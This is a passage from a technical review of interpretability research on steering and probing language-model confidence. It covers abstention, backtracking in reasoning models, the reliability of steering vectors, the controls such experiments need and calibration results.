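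The mediation analysis would be more informative if it measured confidence as the best answer's share of the total probability on the four answers. The researchers rescaled the probabilities this way when they compared prompts with and without the option to abstain, but not here. They did control for question difficulty, which left the share of the effect passing through confidence at about 71%, but that control doesn't address the overlap between the confidence measure and the decision to abstain.

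Another experiment in the same study shows that the decision rule can affect these probabilities. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, which should change its decision rule but not its assessment of the answers. However, the probability GPT-4o gave to its best answer changed with the threshold. Among questions with similar probabilities, the threshold made little further difference to how often GPT-4o abstained. A mediation analysis like the one for Gemma would therefore probably attribute much of this instruction's effect to confidence.

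The steering vector has the same weakness as the mediation analysis. In the group with small margins, Gemma was close to abstaining, giving its best answer an average probability of 29% and abstaining 27%. In the other group, the averages were 64% and 12%. The researchers used prompts that offered abstention so that the vector would reflect the confidence Gemma uses when deciding whether to abstain, but the vector may partly represent being about to abstain, or even being about to write "5", which was always the number for abstaining. Kumaran later avoided this problem in Gemma 4 by steering with the part of a stated-confidence vector that was unrelated to token probabilities.

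The study has better evidence than its steering results that models use confidence to decide whether to abstain. The researchers measured token-probability confidence and stated confidence in prompts without the option to abstain. Both measures predicted later abstention in all four models analyzed, and each improved the prediction beyond what the other provided. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%, and Gemma did so at about 38%. These are only correlations, but they don't depend on a margin that includes abstention.

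### Backtracking in reasoning models

Cheng and colleagues built their vector from confidence ratings alone and tested it on backtracking. Reasoning models often propose an answer and then backtrack, or go over their work again. In about 87% of the runs that Cheng and colleagues sampled from three models, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet the models averaged about eight proposals per run. When a proposal did not end the reasoning, the next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 2% of the time after a final proposal.

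The researchers built the confidence vector from activations recorded just before the model rated a proposal from 0 to 9. They added the vector earlier in the text, at the end of the proposal, without asking for a rating, and measured the probability that the next word would signal backtracking. For comparison, they built a commitment vector from the average difference between activations at final proposals and at earlier ones.

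The table shows results for 500 proposals, half of them final. The vectors were very large, as long as a typical activation, but the researchers added them at only one token. R1-Distill is a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Vector | Backtracking, vector subtracted | Backtracking, vector added | Rating, vector subtracted | Rating, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
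| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36 points | −22 points | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| | Commitment | +26 points | −30 points | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | +42 points | −22 points | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| | Commitment | +40 points | −24 points | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Confidence | +40 points | −34 points | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| | Commitment | +43 points | −38 points | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Cheng and colleagues built a confidence vector and a commitment vector from each of five datasets. They reported the best vector of each kind, chosen separately for backtracking and for ratings, so the figures slightly overstate the effects of both kinds. The confidence vector changed backtracking about as much as the commitment vector, which was made for that purpose, but the commitment vector changed ratings much less than the confidence vector did.

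This asymmetry suggests that the confidence vector changes something that influences both ratings and backtracking, while the commitment vector acts closer to the choice of the next word. The words each vector favors fit this reading. In Olmo, adding the confidence vector favors words such as "flawless", and subtracting it favors "questionable". Adding the commitment vector favors the marker that ends the reasoning, and subtracting it favors "However" and "But". The cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged 0.03 near the layers where the confidence vector worked best.

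The ceiling on the rating scale makes the asymmetry look smaller than it is. In the third of proposals with the lowest initial ratings, the confidence vector raised ratings by 1.9 to 2.5 points and the commitment vector raised them by 0.4 to 1.2. The 1.2-point increase was in Qwen, where the commitment vector had nearly half the effect of the confidence vector, so the separation between the two vectors is incomplete.

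### Digits, position and tone

The confidence vector might encode something other than confidence. It can't just encode "write a high digit", because the model wasn't about to write a digit when Cheng and colleagues measured backtracking. Vectors they built with two other rating formats had similar effects on backtracking. All three formats ranked proposals almost identically, with average rank correlations of at least 0.93.

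Position in the text is a more plausible confound. Ratings tend to rise as a model approaches its final answer, so the vector could represent "late in the reasoning" rather than confidence. The researchers built another vector from high- and low-rated proposals matched for position. Matching removed 83% of the average difference in position, and the new vector kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

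Tone is harder to rule out as an explanation. A vector that makes a model write more confidently should make "Wait" less likely, even if the model's assessment is the same. When the researchers had models rewrite their proposals, steering did change how confident the wording sounded.

They also compared steering with editing the text, using proposals that the model was about to question. Adding the vector lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 points, while appending a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is 12", lowered it by 3 to 31 points. But the confident sentence was better at ending the reasoning, raising the share of runs that finished within 128 tokens by 16 to 44 points, compared with 10 to 26 for steering. Even a neutral sentence, such as "So the answer is 12", raised that share by 6 to 24 points. Steering a single token probably often delays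 the next check instead of preventing it.

### Longer runs and accuracy

Steering every token after a proposal had a more lasting effect. Cheng and colleagues continued runs from proposals that had not ended the reasoning. Adding the confidence vector shortened the rest of the run by an average of 1,323 tokens, with two to six fewer proposals depending on the model. Subtracting it lengthened the run by 2,511 tokens, with three to six more proposals. Overall accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it stable.

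Overall accuracy can stay stable while some answers improve and others get worse. The researchers therefore looked separately at wrong proposals on problems where the model had also proposed the right answer, in the same run or another, and at right proposals on problems where the model had sometimes finished with a wrong answer. The table shows their total counts across the three models.

| Steering | Wrong proposal, right final answer | Right proposal, wrong final answer |
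|---|---|---|
| Toward low confidence | 136 of 744 (18%) | 73 of 652 (11%) |
| None | 121 of 744 (16%) | 58 of 652 (9%) |
| Toward high confidence | 97 of 744 (13%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

When steered toward lower confidence, the models corrected 15 more wrong answers than with no steering, but also gave up 15 more right ones. When steered toward higher confidence, they kept more of their right and wrong answers alike. The differences are small, and each proposal contributed four runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But they are what we would expect if steering changes how readily a model revises its answer without helping it recognize which answers need revision. Gemma's abstentions showed much the same pattern.

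In normal use, nobody knows in advance where a model will propose an answer, so Cheng and colleagues also steered from the first token, using a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. This shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, although with 30 problems and four runs each, that drop could be due to chance. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering kept average accuracy within 0.7 points of the original, but shortened responses by only 3% to 10%. They suggest that raising confidence too early stops a model from reconsidering steps that the rest of its reasoning depends on.

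### Detecting and correcting errors

Reconsidering an answer helps only if the model can find a better one. In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma 3 27B answer each trivia question again after judging its first answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted.

Stated confidence predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, but not which corrections would succeed. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had rejected the first. Among 856 such replacements, stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.52, and combining it with token probabilities and the strength of Gemma's verdict did no better than chance.

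A linear probe at the post-answer position did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.61. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the best combination of the model's outputs. When Gemma had to label how two sentences were logically related, the probe reached 0.86. These results suggest that the activations contain some information, missing from the model's stated confidence, about whether it can fix an error. The probe's advantage remained after controlling for a separate estimate of how likely the model was to know the answer.

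The probe was much better at predicting Gemma's own verdict. Among wrong answers, it predicted rejection with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the model's outputs. Its score also correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma later favored "yes" over "no".

The causal evidence from patching also concerns the verdict, but the evidence about successful corrections is only predictive. A developer could still use the probe to decide when to ask a model for a second attempt. Raising or lowering confidence with a fixed vector would not help in the same way, because the vector contains no information about the particular question.

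### Separating assessment from caution

The rate of abstention can't distinguish a change in a model's assessment from a change in its caution. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes the decision with the formula

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)/\tau}}$$

where $C$ is the model's confidence, $T$ is the threshold it applies, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change from answering to abstaining is. Only the difference between $T$ and $C$ matters. Raising confidence by ten points on every question therefore has exactly the same effect as lowering the threshold by ten points.

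A researcher could separate them by letting the model bet against itself. After answering, the model could bet that its answer is right, bet that it is wrong, or pass. A correct bet would earn one point and an incorrect bet would lose two. The model should then back its answer if it thinks the chance of being right is above two thirds, bet against it if the chance is below one third, and otherwise pass. Three kinds of vector that all make a model abstain more would have different effects on its bets:

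| What the vector does | Bets that the answer is right | Bets that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the model's assessment | Fewer | More |
| Makes the model more cautious | Fewer | Fewer |
| Makes the model less willing to stand by an answer | Fewer | No change |

The researcher would also need to vary which number or letter stands for each choice. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept a task the same but changed the labels the model had to output. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. If a confidence vector behaved this way, it would push the model toward a particular label, such as "5", rather than toward abstaining.

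A confidence vector needs to be compared with equally long vectors for other contrasts, such as formal and informal writing, because random vectors are not a sufficient control. In the same study, a vector for the intended task had a normalized effect of 0.54 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of equal length, but three structured comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67.

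Even a vector that changed bets in the right way might not correspond to anything the model normally uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes between finding a way to control a behavior and finding a variable that the model uses to produce it. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which differed across the three models. In Olmo and Qwen without steering, activations lay further along the confidence direction at final proposals than at earlier ones, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In R1-Distill the correlation was zero, even though steering along the direction strongly affected its backtracking. Models also sometimes stopped without expressing confidence, writing that they had spent long enough on the problem and would go with the answer they had.

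## How reliable is confidence steering, and what else does it change?

A vector that raises average stated confidence can still lower it on many questions. Suppose steering adds 30 points to half of the ratings and takes 10 points off the rest. The average rises by 10, but unlike a uniform 10-point increase, uneven changes can reverse the order of the ratings. If a right answer rated 60 loses 5 points and a wrong answer rated 40 gains 25, the wrong answer is then rated 10 points higher.

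### Examples pushed the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave the first broad account of this variation. They built CAA vectors from 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's personality and behaviour, and tested them on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they took the raw token score of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the score of the other answer:

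$$m(\alpha) = \text{score}(y^{+}) - \text{score}(y^{-})$$

They measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of steering strength adds 2 to $m$, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The answer format explained part of the variation. Although the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A as often as B in the training data, the vector often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, and which letter worked better depended on the dataset. Similarly, reversing the rating scale in half of the prompts would stop a confidence vector from encoding "write a high number", but the vector might still work much better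 on one scale than on the other.

Tan and colleagues also applied their vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new ones, but the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Transfer was best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. When confidence vectors are taken from a base model and applied to an assistant, the two models' unsteered behaviour differs a lot. Without steering, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated about 50% confidence and the assistant version 88%, which may be one reason why weak steering barely affected the assistant.

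### What predicts failure

A researcher can get some warning of these failures from the examples used to build the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $v$ is the average difference, their agreement is the average cosine similarity:

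$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v\cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Suppose a dataset has two pairs, with both negative activations at (0, 0) and the positive ones at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average difference is (3, 0), and the agreement is 0.95. If the positive activations were (3, 4) and (3, −4), CAA would build the same vector, but the agreement would be only 0.6. If we then added the vector to a negative activation, the result would be 4 away from its positive partner, which is more than the vector's length of 3. Im and Li prove that the average difference minimizes the mean squared distance, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a good result for any individual example.

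Braun also found better steering when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a related measure, the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

The first term in the denominator is the sum of the variances of all the entries among the positive activations, and the second is the same sum for the negative ones. In the example, the ratio is 9/1 = 9 when agreement is high and 9/16, or about 0.56, when it is low.

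Across 38 datasets, the ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Agreement predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. Both measures predict which vectors will work well on average, but not which questions a given vector will fail on. All the tests used multiple-choice answers.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. But noisy examples can also cause low agreement. Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which the target feature was a single direction by construction, then mixed in random amounts of other features. The CAA vector tended to match the true direction more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). Noisy examples can therefore produce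 a poor vector even if the model represents the behaviour as a single direction.

Steering can also fail because later layers amplify some directions much more than others. Suppose a steering vector is (10, 2), and each unit of the first entry raises the target answer's score by 0.1 on every question. Each unit of the second entry raises the score by 0.5 on question A but lowers it by 0.9 on question B. The vector's total effect is 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 on question A and 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8 on question B. Without the second entry, the effect would be 1 on both questions. That entry makes up less than 4% of the vector's squared length, but it reverses the effect on question B.

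Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, argue that CAA vectors contain a small component of this kind. To find it, they measured curvature, which is how fast the slope of the model's response changes as the steering vector changes. If $L(v)$ is the average negative log-probability of a token that signals the behaviour, the curvature along a direction $u$ of length 1 is

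$$u^{\top} H u, \qquad H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 15 directions with the most curvature, called sharp directions, held only 1% to 5% of the CAA vector's squared length. Steering with this part of the vector alone favoured the wrong token on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. The count uses only the two tokens' probabilities after steering, so it may include inputs on which the model already preferred the wrong token.

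Removing the sharp component improved the results, which is a better reason to take the explanation seriously. The trimmed vector had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 to the original, yet it did better in all 25 tests of free-form writing. None of the tests concerned confidence, but the same correction would be easy to try on a confidence vector, since computing the sharp directions took about 40 seconds per layer.

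### How often do confidence ratings move the wrong way?

Miao and Ungar's averages show that steering must rarely have shifted confidence in the wrong direction in some of their experiments. The strongest positive steering raised Mistral's average confidence on MATH from 64.7% to 99.0%. Ratings can't exceed 100, so at most a tenth of them could have been below 90. The vector was reliable in that it raised almost every low rating, but ratings this close to 100 can convey little about which problems are hard.

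The same steering strength raised Qwen's average confidence on TruthfulQA from 60% to 64%, a change consistent with many more reversals. Ratings might have risen by 4 points on every question, or risen by 20 on three fifths of the questions and fallen by 20 on the rest.

Ratings vary from sample to sample, so if a researcher compares one steered rating with one unsteered rating for each question, some reversals will occur by chance. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by using token scores. A confidence study could do the same by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding up the results. On a scale with only the ratings 20 and 80, for example, probabilities of 25% and 75% give an expected rating of 65.

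Miao and Ungar's method already produces one difference vector per question, so agreement among the vectors is also easy to compute. But it uses the same notes for every question, so the differences might agree only because they all include the effect of the instructions in those notes. A fairer test would build the steering vector from some of the notes and measure its agreement with the differences produced by the others.

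### The size of the push

Experiments on confidence have used vectors of very different lengths. The table shows how far each vector would turn an activation if the two were perpendicular. It also shows how much of the original activation would remain after normalization, which rescales an activation to a standard length before a layer uses it.

| Experiment | Length of added vector, relative to the activation | Turn | Original activation remaining |
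|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | 1.5% to 6% | 1° to 3° | More than 99% |
| Kumaran and colleagues, rating an answer | 6% and 15% | 3° and 9° | More than 98% |
| Miao and Ungar, main experiments | 25% to 75% | 14° to 37° | 97% to 80% |
| Cheng and colleagues, single token | 100% | 45° | 71% |

If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and $r$ times as long, normalization shrinks the original activation to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of the size it would have without steering. At $r = 0.75$, this weakens the original activation by a fifth, including its information about the question.

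Natural activations can be much closer together than this. At the line break after Gemma's answer, the range Kumaran and colleagues measured for 90% of natural pairs corresponds to angles of less than 4°. Activations may vary more at other tokens or in other models, because this comparison always used the same token in the same place. Even so, turning an activation by 37° probably takes it well outside its normal range, where the model's response reveals little about how it usually works.

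A researcher can check whether a steering push is unusually large by recording unsteered activations at the same token and layer and measuring how much they vary along the steering direction. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 along that direction. A push of 3% of that length moves the activation by 0.6 standard deviations, which is within normal variation, while a push of 75% moves it by 15 standard deviations, far outside that range.

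An activation can also be normal in each direction separately but unusual in combination. If two entries nearly always rise and fall together, raising only one of them creates a pattern the model rarely produces. The Mahalanobis distance detects this by taking the covariance $\Sigma$ of normal activations into account:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average unsteered activation. If steered activations have much larger distances than held-out unsteered ones (those not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$), the push is too large to represent normal behaviour.

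### Side effects and the choice of layer

Steering at the right layer can make a vector more effective while disturbing the model less. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for such layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. If the correct token ranks first, the model already represents the answer at that layer in a form the output step can use. In each of five models, across 24 concept pairs, the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

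To measure side effects, Billa steered Gemma 2 2B on 50 unrelated prompts and calculated how much its next-token probabilities changed. Steering efficiency is the increase in the target token's probability divided by that change. For sequences such as the days of the week, efficiency was 1.31 at layer 24 of 26 and zero at the middle layer. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the layer chosen with the logit lens and 0.09 at the middle layer.

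Steering at the layer with the fewest side effects may reveal the least about a model's confidence. Billa explains that vectors work at these layers because the output step converts them fairly directly into higher scores for the target tokens. A confidence vector that works this way may simply favour high numbers rather than change the model's assessment. This is a serious possibility for Miao and Ungar's results, because they steered at late layers. Steering Gemma at the line break after its answer gives better evidence that its assessment changed, because the effect has to pass through later tokens and layers before it reaches the rating.

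### Steering compared with prompting

Telling a model what to do can work better than steering it. AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in January 2025, compared prompting with steering on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To score well, a response had to include a given concept, follow the user's request and be fluent. Prompting beat every steering method tested, including difference-of-means vectors and features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate components. Difference-of-means vectors were much better at detecting whether a concept was present than at steering toward it.

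Members of the same group later developed a better way to make steering vectors. Instead of averaging activations, they trained each vector to make the steered model more likely to produce responses with the concept than responses without it. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it. The trained vectors also continued to suppress concepts under adversarial prompts that made written instructions fail.

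AxBench did not test confidence, but prompting is a strong alternative to steering there too. On the questions that Miao and Ungar used to build their vectors, changing or removing the note in the prompt could move the confidence rating by more than 50 points. Steering moved average confidence by 12 to 76 points between its two strongest settings, depending on the model and dataset. This comparison is biased towards prompting, because Miao and Ungar dropped questions on which the notes had less effect.

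A researcher can vary a steering vector's strength continuously and apply it at a chosen token without changing the text. This makes steering useful for studying where a model uses information about its confidence, even if a written instruction would change the confidence rating more easily.

### Controls for a steering experiment

A convincing experiment needs to show that the vector's effect is specific to confidence. The most common control is a random vector of the same length, which Kazei used when steering small models toward refusal and Azizi and colleagues used in their study of curvature. The abstention experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared the vector with its opposite, which helps rule out general disruption but doesn't show that the vector represents confidence.

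Random vectors are a weak control because they mostly miss the directions the model is sensitive to. A random vector with 3,584 entries has, on average, about 0.4% of its squared length in any 15 directions. The CAA vectors that Azizi and colleagues tested had 1% to 5% in the 15 directions to which the model was most sensitive. A CAA vector for almost any concept might therefore have a larger effect than a random one.

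Steering with vectors for unrelated concepts, such as formality, is a harder test. Among the confidence studies, Cheng and colleagues came closest with their commitment vector, but commitment is related to confidence, so it tests a finer distinction. Kumaran and colleagues instead controlled for disruption by making similar changes at a neighbouring token.

The researcher should also report how often steering produces unusable output. If half of the steered responses contain no rating and the researcher drops them, the average covers only the questions on which the model still followed the format. The abstention experiment took Gemma's choice from the probabilities of the five option numbers, so it could easily miss a growing tendency to write something else.

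Steering confidence may also change accuracy, so accuracy has to be measured separately. The abstention study measured it on the questions Gemma answered, and Cheng and colleagues measured it in complete runs. In their rating prompt, Miao and Ungar instruct the model not to solve the problem, so their steering results can't show whether such large vectors would damage its answers.

Detecting uneven effects requires results for individual questions. The abstention study compared each question with its own unsteered baseline, which removes stable differences between questions, but its main results are averages. Cheng and colleagues went further by counting how many wrong proposals ended in right answers and how many right proposals ended in wrong ones.

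Finally, measuring the effect of steering requires a stable unsteered baseline. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, Llama's two unsteered averages on MMLU differ by about 30 points, as much as the effect of the strongest negative steering, and the difference is unexplained. Steered and unsteered runs therefore need identical prompts, questions and sampling settings.

### Alternatives to one fixed vector

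Instead of adding the same vector every time, a researcher can move each activation to a chosen position along the steering direction. If $u$ is the steering direction with length 1 and $c$ is the target position, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (c - u\cdot h)\,u$$

Suppose two activations are at positions 2 and 6 along the confidence direction. Adding a vector of length 3 moves them to 5 and 9, while setting both to a target of 5 raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 1. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* develops a target-setting method of this kind. Such a method would stop steering from pushing an already confident model still higher, but using one target for all questions would erase the differences between them along that direction. It still relies on one straight direction.

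Nonlinear methods could help if the model represents confidence nonlinearly. Billa looked for concepts represented this way by training a small neural network to adjust activations before the output step. On questions about capital cities, Gemma 2 2B's output step alone was right at most 28% of the time, while adding the network raised this to 100%. Billa suggests that nonlinear steering might work on concepts like this where a difference of means fails. But Gemma itself got only 60% of these questions right, so the network may have learned some of the answers during its own training, and its high score is weak evidence that the information was already in the activations.

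Billa's main suggestion is to amplify features from sparse autoencoders, but these did worse than difference-of-means vectors on AxBench. Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified such features in Qwen3-4B, which corrected the model's overconfident wording but almost none of its inflated confidence ratings.

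## Can a probe and a steering vector together make stated confidence accurate?

Adding a steering vector at one fixed strength pushes a model's stated confidence in the same direction on easy and hard questions. A probe can help tell those questions apart, but it doesn't change the confidence the model states. Miao and Ungar combined the two by using a probe to set a target for the model's stated confidence on each question, then choosing the steering strength that should produce it.

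### Choosing a strength for each question

In the first stage, the ridge probe uses the activation at the end of the prompt to predict how often the model will solve the problem. Isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions, corrects this prediction, and the corrected value is the target.

The second stage needs to know how far each steering strength moves the model. Miao and Ungar steered the model on the validation questions at strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and recorded the average stated confidence at each. They joined these points with a smooth curve that never reverses direction, so that each confidence level on it corresponds to one strength. If $f(\alpha)$ is the average stated confidence at strength $\alpha$ and $c_q$ is the target for question $q$, the strength to apply is

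$$\alpha_q = f^{-1}(c_q)$$

Suppose the target is 40. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average of 37.4 at a strength of −0.25 and 45.3 without steering. If we draw a straight line between those two points, the strength is

$$\alpha_q = -0.25 + 0.25 \times \frac{40 - 37.4}{45.3 - 37.4} \approx -0.17$$

The actual method has more closely spaced points and a curve instead of a line, so its answer would differ slightly.

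The model then rates its confidence 50 times at this steering strength, and the average is the final estimate. It solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run. Miao and Ungar kept the runs separate because, when they steered a model that solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, larger changes in stated confidence came with lower accuracy.

This calculation doesn't use the model's own rating of the question. Suppose two problems both have a target of 40, but the unsteered model rates one at 20 and the other at 70. Both get a strength of −0.17, so the rating of 20, which was already too low, probably falls further. The direction of steering depends only on whether the target is below or above the model's average unsteered confidence, although Miao and Ungar describe the method as steering overconfident questions down and underconfident ones up. The method can work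 well only if the steering strength largely determines the rating, whatever the question. That is plausible when the added vector can be up to twice as long as the activation.

### The results on MATH

The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points. SteerConf is a prompting method that collects confidence ratings under several instructions, from cautious to confident, and combines them.

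| Model | Token probability | SteerConf | Stated confidence, unsteered | Stated confidence, steered | Reduction from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 24.3 | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 19.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarize this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6 times. They tested the two-stage method only on MATH, so it is unknown whether a probe and a curve fitted on one dataset would work on another.

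Low ECE alone is weak evidence, because a constant confidence estimate can achieve it. Mean absolute error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions, is harder to reduce with a constant estimate. It fell from 20.2 to 10.5 points in Llama, from 40.0 to 9.3 in Mistral and from 36.9 to 11.8 in Qwen. The steered ratings therefore probably distinguish easy problems from hard ones, although there is no AUROC to confirm this.

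The Brier scores after steering are very low, at 0.021 to 0.035, but they appear to compare confidence with empirical accuracy over 50 attempts rather than with whether a single answer was right. If a model solves a problem half the time, a perfect estimate of 50% scores 0.25 against single answers and 0 against empirical accuracy. The scores are therefore not comparable with ordinary Brier scores, such as the 0.103 of the best models on ConfidenceBench.

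Averaging 50 ratings also makes the method look better than it would to a user who sees only one. If single ratings of the same question had a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging would reduce that to less than three points. Reporting a single rating would then add about 0.04 to the squared error, raising Llama's score from 0.024 to about 0.06. An average of 60 could come from a model that alternates between 25 and 95.

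### What does steering add to the probe's number?

The comparison omits the most obvious alternative, reporting the probe's estimate directly. That estimate is available before the model states any confidence, and isotonic regression has already calibrated it. Steering that hit every target exactly would only reproduce that estimate, and misses would add error unless they happened to reflect useful information in the model that the probe doesn't capture.

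The Qwen results suggest that the steered ratings were less well calibrated than the probe's own estimates. Errors in opposite directions cancel within each bin in ECE, but not in mean absolute error. For Qwen the two are almost equal, at 10.7 and 11.8 points, so most errors within a bin must have had the same direction. A calibrated probe shouldn't be so consistently biased on similar questions. A likely cause is that steering could not move Qwen's ratings far enough toward some of the targets.

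*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports the missing comparison for a different task, forecasting real events. Over 3,020 responses, a probe's output had an ECE of 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the probability the model stated. Using the probe's output therefore improved calibration without any steering. It did not separate right forecasts from wrong ones any better, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated probability, so rescaling the stated probabilities on held-out questions might have improved calibration just as much.

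The MATH comparison also omits rescaled stated confidence. The two-stage method uses labelled validation questions to calibrate its output, but the unsteered ratings were not calibrated this way. Applying isotonic regression to those ratings would take almost no extra work and might remove much of the overconfidence in Mistral and Qwen.

Using the same steering strength for every question would be another useful baseline, because it would show how much of the improvement depends on the probe. Zhao and colleagues lowered both ECE and the Brier score this way in six combinations of model and dataset. Moderate strengths usually worked best, and stronger steering either didn't improve calibration further or made it worse.

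Fixed steering is not always so effective. When Nikas and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B along their ambiguity directions, the smoothed calibration error on ambiguous questions fell only from 54.3 to 45.8 points, far less than with fine-tuning, and the answers overlapped less with the reference answers. Ordinary rescaling substantially reduced calibration error on their multiple-choice tests.

Steering could still be worth doing if it changed what the model does next. A model that is less confident in an answer might recheck it or decline to give it, as in the experiments on backtracking and abstention. But the two-stage method steers only a separate rating, so only a number carries over to the solution. To test whether steering has a wider benefit, a researcher could steer the model in one condition and write the probe's number into the conversation in another, then compare how well the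 model's decisions to answer or abstain match its accuracy.

### Correcting only the answers a probe flags

Most confident answers may be right, so lowering confidence on every answer could make the model underconfident on many correct ones. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to lower confidence only on answers likely to be wrong. Their method, probe-conditioned head intervention, changes the output of attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens.

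Two models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, answered mathematics problems and ended each response with "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they were confident. Qwen marked 97.5% of its responses "yes". A linear probe then learned to separate wrong answers from right ones among those marked "yes". It used activations from the fixed text between the answer and the label, so an intervention there could not change the answer.

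If the probe gives a probability $p$ of at least 0.5 that a confident answer is wrong, the method multiplies the output of each chosen head by

$$1 + (g - 1)\,p$$

and otherwise leaves the head alone. Training finds a separate value of $g$ for each head. For a head with $g$ = 0.2 and a probe output of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.28, which removes most of the head's contribution. The training objective rewards pushing wrong answers toward "no" and penalizes weakening "yes" on right ones. It also keeps $g$ close to 1 for heads that don't help. Qwen's probe used layer 18, and the method adjusted 128 heads in the next four layers.

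The table shows the results of intervening at the last token before the label.

| | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 21.9 → 11.7 points | 0.67 → 0.90 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.3 → 16.9 points | 0.77 → 0.82 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

These percentages cover only answers that the model originally marked "yes". Suppose Qwen gives 1,000 such answers and 780 are right, which is roughly what its original calibration error implies. The intervention would change the mark to "no" on about 181 wrong answers and 84 right ones. About 95% of the answers still marked "yes" would be right, but so would nearly a third of those changed to "no".

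Intervening at the five preceding tokens instead gave a better balance in Qwen: it corrected 63.3% of the wrong answers, damaged 5.1% of the right ones and reduced calibration error to 9.2 points. In Gemma, the same change corrected only 9.5% of wrong answers. Gemma's probes were also less accurate, so the intervention had a weaker signal.

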